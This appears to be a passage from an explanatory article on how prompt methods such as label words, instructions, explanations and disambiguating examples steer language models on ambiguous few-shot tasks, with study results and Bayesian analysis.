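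Adding disambiguating examples made the prompt unambiguous. The intended feature fitted all sixteen examples, and the unwanted one fitted only eight, no better than chance. As with the balanced film prompt, a learner would ignore the unwanted feature whether it dropped contradicted rules or weighed correlations. Text-davinci-002 often still used the unwanted feature, which suggests that its biases from training outweighed the sixteen examples.

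The strength of the default made a large difference. On the comments, where text-davinci-002 had no clear default, explanations raised its average accuracy on the other features from 54.1% to 86.5%. On the reviews, the average started at 2.7%, and no method raised it above 48.3%.

### Steering the film and restaurant prompt

These averages also hide some complete successes. The table gives rule accuracy (%) on reviews when the intended feature was something other than sentiment.

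| Method | Base GPT-3: film or restaurant | text-davinci-002: film or restaurant | text-davinci-002: length | text-davinci-002: words in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Label words | 99.0 | 99.5 | 72.3 | 12.8 |
| Instruction | 22.4 | 98.9 | 18.9 | 38.3 |
| Explanations | 74.2 | 73.6 | 57.4 | 44.0 |
| Half the examples disambiguating | 99.7 | 99.3 | 23.9 | 43.8 |

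On the film prompt, any one of three methods was enough to switch text-davinci-002 from labelling almost entirely by sentiment to labelling almost entirely by topic. Explanations were the best method on average but the worst on this prompt.

Length and capitals were much harder to teach, even though the model's default towards sentiment was only slightly stronger. The final punctuation mark was harder still. With eight disambiguating examples, text-davinci-002 followed the punctuation rule 2.0% of the time, up from 0.9%. Explanations raised that to 49.5%, but a model that gave every review the same answer would score 50%, so text-davinci-002 may not have learned to look at punctuation.

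### Which features the methods could steer

Si and colleagues give the clearest breakdown for sentence pairs. The table shows text-davinci-002's baseline rule accuracy (%) for the other feature and the change in percentage points.

| Method | Government text or fiction | Government text or telephone call | Length | Negation | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.7 | 39.5 | 27.3 | 34.7 | 39.2 |
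| Label words | +66.8 | +58.2 | −4.5 | −0.9 | −3.2 |
| Instruction | +42.0 | +41.3 | +6.8 | +28.7 | −3.8 |
| Explanations | +47.7 | +51.8 | +26.5 | +9.1 | +3.1 |
| Half the examples disambiguating | +37.3 | +45.9 | +12.8 | +0.7 | +12.7 |

Genre was easy to steer, and label words alone raised accuracy at telling government text from fiction to 95.5%. Accuracy on word overlap (whether every word of the second sentence also appears in the first) changed by at most 12.7 points, to 51.9%. Length and negation fell in between, and each responded to a different method.

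Label words probably worked on genre because "government" and "fiction" resemble the content of the texts they label. On BoolQ, when the intended feature was the question's opening word, the labels "be" and "do" similarly raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 20.3% to 99.9%, while a written instruction to use that feature lowered it to 16.5%. Such labels let the model match a label to a text directly. With "Overlap?" and the answers "yes" and "no", the model has to understand the question and then compare two sentences.

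Si and colleagues suggest that models have trouble recognising features such as overlap. If so, a low score may mean that the model can't detect the feature, rather than that the prompt failed to change its default. But this can't fully explain base GPT-3's results. Without any steering, it followed overlap 69.5% of the time, so it could detect the feature to some extent. Adding explanations that named overlap lowered the figure to 50.0%, the score a model would get by giving the same label every time.

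### Instructions and the base model

The two models differed most in their response to instructions. Averaged over the other features, instructions added 24.2 points for text-davinci-002 and subtracted 2.4 for base GPT-3. On the film prompt, an instruction to distinguish IMDb film reviews from Yelp reviews lowered base GPT-3's topic accuracy from 43.9% to 22.4% and made the model more likely to label by sentiment. One possible reason is that the instruction was worded as a request to "predict" something about a "review", and such sentences usually introduce sentiment labels in ordinary documents.

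The same base model responded well to label words, although these often came with a short question that named the feature. One difference is that the question appeared in every example, while the instruction appeared once. Tong and colleagues show that an ideal learner gains no more evidence from an instruction copied next to every example than from one stated once, because all the copies come from a single choice by the writer. Base GPT-3 did not behave like this ideal learner, perhaps because a repeated question and answer gave it a local pattern to continue.

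The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction training, because the two models also differed in their pre-training data, and text-davinci-002 started lower on the other features, which left it more room to gain. In final accuracy, base GPT-3 did better than text-davinci-002 with label words (62.5% against 54.9%) and with disambiguating examples (65.5% against 51.6%). The newer model, text-davinci-002, followed instructions better, but its stronger bias toward the standard task made it harder to steer with examples.

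### AmbiBench

Tamkin and colleagues had already found a similar divide with a simpler test, called AmbiBench. It contains short sentences generated from templates, such as "The duck is in the canyon." Each sentence has two features, and the task is to answer X or Y according to one of them. The six features form three pairs:

| Pair | Sentence template |
|---|---|
| Human or animal; indoor or outdoor place | The [person or animal] is in the [place]. |
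| Pronoun; religious or secular leader | [He or She] is in the [place] with the [leader]. |
| Proper or common noun; negated or not | [Name or person] [is, was, may not be] in the [place]. |

Because the researchers generated the sentences, they could control exactly how much the prompt revealed. In one experiment, each prompt had two labelled examples that fitted both features, followed by a sentence on which the features disagreed. An informative instruction named the feature, while an otherwise identical uninformative one replaced the name with "[category withheld]". Each model answered 720 prompts at each level, but each human participant answered only one prompt, so that people could not learn from earlier prompts.

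With the informative instruction, people scored 100% on five of the six tasks, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close. Every other model did fairly badly, including the base GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, a similar-sized model from AI21 and OpenAI's smaller instruction-trained models. A model therefore needed both size and instruction training to use a plain statement of the task.

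Another experiment withheld the feature's name and gave up to twenty examples instead. After each answer, the person or model saw the correct label and then the next sentence. Here the features varied independently, so the examples gradually showed which one mattered.

A short calculation shows how quickly they could do so. Before any examples, four rules are possible, since either feature could decide the label and X could stand for either of its values. The first example rules out two of them, leaving one rule for each feature. Those two rules disagree on half of all sentences, so the chance that both still fit after $n$ examples is

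$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The chance that the examples leave the correct feature ambiguous is 50% after two examples, about 6% after five and about one in 500,000 after twenty. The researchers compared the models with a Bayesian oracle, a perfect learner that guesses until the examples show which feature is the right one and then always answers correctly. It would therefore be right about 97% of the time after five examples.

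Every model was much less accurate than the oracle. The best, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the human participants, who performed about as well as AI21's model and curie, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights. Size alone did not improve accuracy, since curie beat the 175-billion-weight base model. Instruction training lowered the accuracy of the curie-sized model and greatly raised that of the largest.

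Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the result superhuman. The study had 96 participants, sixteen for each feature, and they may have tired over twenty questions. People also did better than any model when an instruction named the feature, so whether people or models did better depended on how the prompt conveyed the task.

They also asked the models to name the withheld category after all twenty examples. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 often could not, except when the category was proper nouns or religious leaders. These were small tests, with ten or twenty answers per task, but they show that a model of that generation could follow a rule it could not state. Asking such a model which rule it had inferred would have been an unreliable way to check a prompt.

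Extra training helped more than model size did. The researchers trained base GPT-3 further on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. Training on the same number of prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve the results. The benefit came from practice at working out which feature matters, and a prompt writer cannot provide that practice.

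A smaller test asked text-davinci-002 to write commands that create storage on Amazon's cloud service. Both examples were for people with Japanese names, and both placed the storage in Japan. When the next request came from someone with a non-Japanese name, the model sometimes switched to another region, and did so far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example that paired a name from the requester's group with storage in Japan made the model almost always correct for other names from that group. A single disambiguating example was enough here, whereas eight failed to teach the same model to use punctuation.

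### Newer models

Both studies used models from 2022, so the details of their rankings are now dated. Current models follow instructions far better than base GPT-3 and can reason before answering, and neither study tested a model that reasoned at length. They also covered only a small part of the problem. AmbiBench prompts have two candidate features each, but the AmbiBench paper notes that real prompts may have any number.

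A search of preprints found no replication of either study on models from 2025 or 2026, and no later experiment comparing label words, instructions, explanations and disambiguating examples on the same ambiguous prompts, though such work may exist elsewhere. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) is the closest later work and compares written descriptions with labelled examples on recent models.

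They measured how many examples a description is worth. If a model's errors are as small with two examples and a description as with twelve examples and no description, the description is worth ten examples. They call this number the effective sample size.

In the test closest to the film prompt, the model sorted messages into folders A and B. Each message had or lacked six properties, such as requesting a payment or concerning travel. Each rule used exactly two of them, for example "A if it requests a payment and doesn't concern travel, otherwise B". There are 15 pairs of properties and 4 ways to require each pair, which makes 60 possible rules. The prompt described this family of rules and stated that all 60 were equally likely. It then gave a note about the rule, up to four sorted messages, and four new ones.

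A broad note named one of the two properties, which left 20 possible rules. A specific note named both and stated whether one of them had to be present or absent, which left 2. The table shows how many examples the specific note was equivalent to for a perfect Bayesian reasoner, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Who reads the note | No sorted messages | 2 sorted messages | 4 sorted messages |
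|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoner | 3.7 | 11.4 | 14.8 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 14.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol, brief reasoning | 3.3 | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | 3.7 | 13.5 | More than 28 |

The specific note became more valuable as examples were added, because the note narrowed the possible rules and the examples could then decide between those left. Suppose the note establishes that a message must request a payment and that travel is the other property. Two rules remain, and they disagree only on messages that request a payment, which are half of all messages. Two random examples therefore have a 75% chance of including at least one that shows which rule is right. Without the note, the examples would have to narrow down 60 rules.

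Without examples, the broad note did not help even the perfect reasoner, because exactly a quarter of the 60 rules assign any given message to A, and so do exactly a quarter of the 20 rules left after the note. With two examples, the note was worth 1.4 more examples. Similarly, telling the model that the labels depend on sentiment helps little until something shows whether 1 means favourable.

The last row is misleading on its own because GPT-6 Sol without reasoning learned so slowly from examples that a note could replace many of them. With the specific note and two examples, its average squared error was 0.130, against 0.027 for the perfect reasoner. A perfect reasoner with the note and no examples would have an error of about 0.125, so the model seems to have learned almost nothing from the two examples.

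Nguyen and colleagues also tested a specific note that the prompt described as having a 50% chance of being wrong. A good reasoner should trust such a note less when the sorted messages count against it, rather than always giving it the same weight. On the new messages where these two approaches gave clearly different predictions, Haiku 5.5 was closer to the good reasoner 90% of the time with two examples and 99% with four. GPT-6 Sol was closer 77% and 87% of the time with brief reasoning, but only 45% without any.

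Their theory helps to explain why even a detailed instruction may need examples. In their model, a task is a list of $d$ unknown numbers, and a description gives an estimate of each. If the description has probability $p$ of being about the right task, the smallest possible error without examples is

$$\left[(1-p^2)\,\tau_0^2 + p^2\,\tau^2\right] d,$$

where $\tau_0$ measures how widely tasks vary and $\tau$ how far a relevant description's estimates are typically off. A more specific description has a smaller $\tau$, but this leaves the first term unchanged.

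With $d = 5$ and $\tau_0^2 = 10$, cutting $\tau$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the value of a fully reliable description from 5.9 examples to about 106. If the description has a 10% chance of being about the wrong task, the same reduction in $\tau$ raises its value only from 4.1 examples to 4.7. After 100 examples, that description is worth 83.5 more examples, because the examples show whether it applies. The researchers therefore advise giving examples alongside any instruction that might be wrong.

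These results don't show whether recent models can overcome a strong default. The sorting prompt stated that every rule was equally likely, and nothing in training had given the models a reason to prefer payment requests over travel. With film prompts, text-davinci-002 started with a 92% preference for sentiment, which a writer who wants topic labels would have to overcome. The 2026 experiments also did not test meaningful label words, explanations or calibration, so the GPT-3 results remain the only direct comparison of those remedies.

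## Whether the methods remove the ambiguity or change the model's default

Rule accuracy shows which rule a model follows, but a high score doesn't show that a method has removed the ambiguity. A method can remove it from the prompt, so that no rival rule fits any longer, or from the model's behaviour, so that the model no longer follows a rival rule. A rule fits the prompt if it gives every example its label and agrees with any statement of the task, which anyone can check by reading the prompt. Checking the behaviour requires testing the model on disambiguating inputs.

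A method can do either without the other. The table shows this with four of Si and colleagues' results for text-davinci-002, each from a prompt that set the intended rule against one rival rule. The percentages are rule accuracy for the intended rule.

| Prompt | Model mostly follows the intended rule | Model mostly follows the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Only the intended rule fits | Topic intended, half the examples disambiguating: 99.3% | Final punctuation mark intended, half the examples disambiguating: 2.0% |
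| The rival also fits | Film prompt, sentiment intended: 92.4% | Film prompt, topic intended: 7.6% |

Both results in the bottom row come from the same prompt and the same answers. A user who meant sentiment would see 92.4% and might think the examples had conveyed the task, but the user's intention only happened to match the model's default. In the punctuation case, the model kept labelling by sentiment even though the examples contradicted that rule eight times.

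### The odds between two rules

Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, separates a reader's default from what the prompt adds to it. Take an ideal reader who assumes that the writer had one rule in mind and weighs the intended rule $h$ against a rival $r$. After $n$ examples, the odds are

$$\frac{P(h \mid \text{prompt})}{P(r \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{P(h)}{P(r)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, h)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, r)}.$$

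The fraction $P(h)/P(r)$ is the prior odds, which measure how plausible the two rules were relative to each other before any examples. A language model gets its prior odds from training, and a strong default means that they are far from 1. Each factor in the product is a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of that example's label under the two rules.

Suppose the reader expects a share $\varepsilon$ of labels to be wrong. If both rules give the label in the prompt, they make it equally probable and the ratio is 1. If only $h$ gives it, the ratio is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. Both rules give all sixteen labels in the film prompt, so the examples leave the odds unchanged and the default determines which rule is favored.

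Now suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 against the intended rule. If a reader expects 5% of labels to be wrong, each disambiguating example multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 19. The odds are then about 5 to 1 against it after one example and 3.6 to 1 in favour after two. If the reader expects 40% of labels to be wrong, each example multiplies the odds by only 1.5. They are still slightly against the rule after eleven examples and reach 1.3 to 1 in favour after twelve.

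| Share of labels expected to be wrong | Factor per disambiguating example | Examples needed to favour the intended rule | Examples needed to make it at least 95% probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 12 | 19 |

The inputs can also be evidence of which task is intended. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), an earlier paper by Tong and colleagues, models the probability of the whole example, input as well as label, under each task. Someone who wants topic labels has to collect reviews of both films and restaurants, whereas someone who wants sentiment labels has little reason to mix them. An ideal reader would therefore lean somewhat towards topic on the film prompt, but text-davinci-002 leaned heavily towards sentiment.

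### How well the account describes real models

The strongest support for the formula comes from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025). They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes/no answers about whether it would say a given statement. All the answers fitted one persona that the model would not normally adopt, such as a psychopath or someone who believes that life has no meaning, so each example was evidence against the model's default.

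The model's behaviour changed slowly at first, then abruptly, then levelled off. Adding up evidence in log-odds produces this shape, but the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues describe it as

$$\log(\text{odds}) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the log of the prior odds, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted numbers. The odds become even when $N = (-b/\gamma)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0$, this is the ordinary Bayesian formula. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, the reader who expects 5% wrong labels would need three examples instead of two, but the reader who expects 40% would need 129 instead of twelve.

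Predictions for conditions left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities across five sets of questions. The fit used average behaviour, so it is less informative about any single prompt. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the prior odds from the same curves instead of measuring them separately.

Activation steering also changed the model's default directly, without changing the prompt. It adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while the model processes the prompt, and here it shifted the log-odds by an amount roughly proportional to the vector's size. Steering towards the persona reduced the number of examples the model needed to adopt it, and steering away increased that number. This pattern did not hold for very large vectors, and steering had no clear effect on some other models.

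Newer models can do the Bayesian calculation when the prompt supplies the numbers. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, each prompt listed a few noisy readings of a hidden average, with a standard deviation of 60, and asked for the next reading. The prompt also included a sentence giving the average's approximate value. When that sentence gave a standard deviation of 10, it was as informative as 36 readings. Without reasoning, none of the five models tested got a third of the benefit an ideal reader would get from the sentence, but with reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B got all of it.

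When the prompt then stated a 10% chance that the sentence was wrong, the sentence's value to an ideal reader fell from 34.6 readings to 5.0. Nearly all of the remaining value came from checking the sentence against the readings, and a reader who never revised that 10% would get a value of only 0.3 readings. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched the ideal reader with reasoning but got only about 1 reading of value without it. This shows that they can weigh a stated prior against evidence when they reason, but not how strongly they hold the priors they learned in training, which determines the result on the film prompt.

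The account fits text-davinci-002's results less well. Eight disambiguating examples raised accuracy on the topic rule from 7.6% to 99.3%, but on the punctuation rule only from 0.9% to 2.0%. If rule accuracy is treated as a rough stand-in for probability, the model would have to expect 28% of labels to be wrong in the topic prompt and 47% in the punctuation prompt, though the labels were equally reliable in both. As with word overlap, the model may have had trouble detecting punctuation at all, whereas the formula assumes that the reader can check every rule against every example. The order of the examples also doesn't matter in the formula, but Jiao and colleagues found that the effect of a wrong example depended on its position.

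### What each method does to the odds

Calibration adjusts the label scores after the model produces them, and a fixed adjustment only moves the threshold between the labels. It doesn't change the prior odds between rules or the evidence for them.

Disambiguating examples give the model evidence against the wrong rule. At a 5% error rate, the eight in the balanced film prompt multiply the odds against the topic rule by about 17 billion. They don't help distinguish the intended rule from another rule that also fits all sixteen examples. Varied examples help against such unknown rules, but a rule that usually agrees with the intended one can still fit a large random set of examples.

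An explanation such as "The review is favourable" is evidence that the labels follow sentiment, because someone labelling by sentiment would write it far more often than someone labelling by topic. Sixteen explanations made from one template provide little more evidence than one, just as copies of an instruction count only once. According to Tong and colleagues, paraphrases of an instruction count separately if they are independent given the task. Paraphrases by one writer rarely meet that condition fully, because a writer who has misunderstood the task will repeat the mistake in each.

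A task statement changes the odds for the rules it names. Suppose the examples fit three rules, and the model's prior is 90% for topic, 8% for length and 2% for sentiment. The writer intends sentiment and adds "Ignore whether the review is about a film or a restaurant", which makes topic 1,000 times less likely relative to the other two. Sentiment rises only to 20% and length rises to 79%, so the model would still follow the wrong rule even though the sentence reduced the odds of topic as intended. If the writer instead names sentiment, and this makes it 1,000 times more likely relative to the other two, sentiment rises to 95%.

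An instruction may still leave the odds between two readings unchanged. For example, "positive" could mean either the reviewer's verdict or the mood of the text. A writer would use the same instruction for either meaning, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the model's prior determines which reading it uses.

In Nguyen and colleagues' theory, when a description fixes three of a task's five unknown numbers, almost all the remaining error comes from the other two. In their illustration, such a description is worth 3.2 examples on its own. After 100 examples, it is worth 44, because the examples have by then mostly determined the other two numbers.

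Training also affects how far a statement moves the odds. Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers on prompts in which 10% of the descriptions described the wrong task. When tested on descriptions that were always right, the transformers still gave each one about 88% of full weight and got only 60% of the available benefit.

### Whether a clear statement is enough

The case for saying that a clear statement removes the ambiguity starts from what ambiguity costs. A rival rule causes a mistake only when the reader follows it and the new input is one on which it disagrees with the intended rule. For a reader who picks a rule at random in proportion to its probability, the chance of a wrong answer is

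$$\sum_{r \neq h} P(r \mid \text{prompt}) \; d_r,$$

where $d_r$ is the share of new inputs on which $r$ disagrees with $h$. Suppose the writer intends topic, and the prompt leaves sentiment with a probability of 92%. On a balanced mix of reviews, sentiment and topic disagree half the time, so the chance of a mistake is 46%. If a clear statement cuts the probability of sentiment to 1%, the chance falls to 0.5%.

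More unusual alternative rules add little to the expected error rate. For example, the writer might want "film or restaurant, except that food documentaries count as restaurants". If that rule has a probability of 10% and food documentaries make up one review in a thousand, it adds 0.01 percentage points. A writer who wanted this exception would probably have mentioned it, which makes the rule even less likely.

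*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument for examples. "Albert Einstein was" could continue with "physicist", "German" or "wise". After "Nikola Tesla was inventor; Isaac Newton was mathematician; Marie Curie was chemist", the reader can tell that an occupation should follow. These examples still fit both "what the person is best known for" and "the person's scientific or technical occupation". Both rules give "physicist" for Einstein but might give different answers for Benjamin Franklin. The argument assumes that the examples and the query share one task, so it can't show what happens when they don't.

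People's behaviour supports this view. A plain instruction left endless rules possible, but Tamkin and colleagues' participants had no trouble with this on five of the six AmbiBench tasks.

One argument that the methods don't remove the ambiguity is that changing a fitting rule's label for an input outside the examples produces another rule that fits just as well. If there are 20 possible inputs and the examples cover 16 of them, 16 different two-label rules fit, and each further possible input doubles that number. Stating the rule in words covers inputs that no example shows, but someone still has to apply those words to new cases, and two readers who agree on every past case can disagree on the next. Tamkin and colleagues note that there may even be infinitely many possible tasks.

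The counting argument is sound, but it applies equally to every prompt and every instruction between people, so it can't be a reason to prefer one method. A more practical objection is that $d_r$ can change after the writer has finished the prompt. If food documentaries come to make up a third of the site's reviews, the odd rival's contribution rises from 0.01 to 3.3 points, although neither the prompt nor the model has changed. Rules that nobody thought of are the most likely to cause this, because nobody knows to test for them.

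Lasting doubt is harmless when the remaining rules make almost the same predictions. In Nguyen and colleagues' regression problem, an ideal reader can never be certain whether a description that might be irrelevant was about the task, even with unlimited examples. But the difference between the predictions with and without the description shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. In their illustrations with five or more unknown numbers, this doubt has the same effect as losing less than 0.03 of an example.

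I think the first side is right about stable, well-understood inputs.

A writer who can sample the inputs a prompt will receive can estimate $d_r$ for each rival rule on the list, and a clear statement of the intended rule usually makes their total small. If the inputs are likely to change, even a well-worded prompt will need retesting after they do.

### Recognising a known task or learning a new one

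The Bayesian account assumes that a model uses the pairing of each input with its label. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that random labels often made little difference, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption. Si and colleagues take this finding to suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a task the model already knows. The reviews and the label words may be enough for the model to recognise sentiment classification, whatever labels the reviews carry.

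A model that only recognised tasks would not benefit from a disambiguating example. It would treat a favourable restaurant review the same whether it was labelled 1 or 0, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. Meaningful label words would still help, because they point to a known task. This matches Si and colleagues' finding that label words sometimes steered a model better than unambiguous examples did.

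Recognition can't fully explain how models learn from examples, though. Si and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Pan and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues. Pan and colleagues distinguished task recognition from task learning, while Wei and colleagues showed that models can learn flipped or unrelated labels from examples, and that larger models are better at overriding what the labels normally mean. Bigelow and colleagues swapped the meanings of "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative" for sentences from financial news, and found that learning was gradual and then sudden, much as it was with the personas. In AmbiBench, text-davinci-002 also learned which feature mattered, although the labels X and Y have no meaning.

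In Bayesian terms, recognition and learning differ in the prior. A task the model knows well has a high prior and needs few examples, but an unfamiliar task's prior may be so low that sixteen examples aren't enough. If the model gives a rule zero prior probability, that probability stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains.

### Instructions and examples inside the model

If a statement and a set of examples produced the same internal representation of the task, it would be natural to treat them as different amounts of the same evidence. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, looked for a shared representation using function vectors. A function vector summarises the output of the attention heads that matter most for a task, where attention heads are components that move information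 between positions in the text. Adding a task's function vector to a model's internal state can make the model perform that task on a query with no examples or instruction.

Researchers extracted one vector from examples and another from instructions for about 50 simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital. The instruction vectors raised accuracy on queries without examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But of the 20 most important attention heads for each kind of prompt, only seven were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones.

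Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. Adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues also say that their method's failure to find a common representation doesn't prove that none exists.

This result is compatible with the Bayesian account, since evidence from instructions and examples can still add up in the final odds even if the model processes them separately. It also helps explain why the same model can respond well to examples and poorly to instructions, as base GPT-3 did. In the OLMo 2 family, example vectors worked at every stage of training, whereas instruction vectors improved after supervised training and again after preference training. None of the tasks was designed to be ambiguous, so the experiment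 can't show whether instructions or examples are better at overcoming a model's default.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied ambiguous prompts. Two thirds of the examples fitted more than one mapping, and one third fitted only the right one. In a past-tense task, for instance, "put → put" also fits the rule "copy the word", but "go → went" doesn't.

One study found that the function vector of a whole prompt is close to a weighted sum of vectors from the individual examples. In Gemma 2 2B, the sum matched the whole prompt's vector with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. This resembles the Bayesian formula, in which each example adds its own amount to the log-odds.

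The attention weights also favored the unambiguous examples more when information could flow between examples. On the past-tense task with ten examples, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the important heads' attention to the examples when Wang and colleagues blocked this flow, and 61% when they restored it. Replacing the examples with ones from an unrelated task disrupted this preference more than replacing the query did, except on tasks about capital letters.

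An ideal reader would ignore the ambiguous examples when choosing between the two mappings. The model gave more attention to the informative examples, but the ambiguous ones still received 39%. Wang and colleagues find no sign of a winner-take-all choice at this stage, though they don't rule one out later in the network. This looks more like a shift in the balance between rules than the removal of one. The mechanism would not help with the film prompt, because none of its examples does more than the others to distinguish sentiment from topic.

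### Experiments that tell the two apart

Three tests can show whether a method conveys the intended rule or only moves the default.

**Steering to each rule in turn.** A researcher applies the method once with sentiment as the intended rule and once with topic, and measures the matching rule accuracy each time. If the method carries no information about the writer's intention, the model behaves the same way in both runs, and the two accuracies add up to 1. The useful number is therefore

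$$\text{steerability} = \text{accuracy}(h \text{ when } h \text{ is intended}) + \text{accuracy}(r \text{ when } r \text{ is intended}) - 1.$$

The figures below are invented.

| Effect of the method | Sentiment accuracy, sentiment intended | Topic accuracy, topic intended | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Pushes the model towards topic in both runs | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
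| Conveys the rule, but weakly against the default | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Conveys the rule | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Someone who tested only with topic as the intended rule would see the method in the second row raise accuracy from 0.08 to 0.70 and call it a success. Si and colleagues steered the model towards each rule in turn, but their published averages can't go into this formula because only one of the two sets includes the reviews.

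One way to check whether a method removes the ambiguity is to test a feature that the prompt never mentions. Suppose the favourable reviews in a prompt are all short and about films, and the unfavourable ones are all long and about restaurants, so that sentiment, topic and length all fit the labels. The researcher adds the method, then tests the model on reviews where sentiment and length disagree, with films and restaurants equally common among the favourable and unfavourable reviews. If an instruction to ignore topic only changes the model's default from topic to length, sentiment accuracy on these reviews will be low, even though a test of sentiment against topic might show no problem. Each of Si and colleagues' prompts sets one feature against one other, so their results can't show whether this happens. The same test can be used for counterfactual pairs, which should rule out length even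 if the writer never thought of it.

**Varying the number of contrary examples.** Two methods can both bring rule accuracy to 100% but differ widely in how strongly the model favors the rule. For the reader who expects one label in ten to be wrong, odds of 1,000 to 1 took four contrary examples to overturn, and odds of 20 to 1 would take only two. Adding contrary examples until the model switches therefore measures how far the method moved it. Camassa and Shiller used contrary answers in this way, and some models switched after one while others went fifty without switching.

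Plotting the log-odds against the number of examples, with and without the method, gives more detail. If the method only moves the default, the curve shifts up or down by a constant, as it did with Bigelow and colleagues' steering vectors. If the method changes how much the model learns from each example, the slope changes too. If the model never switched to the rival rule, the method would have removed that rule from its behaviour entirely.
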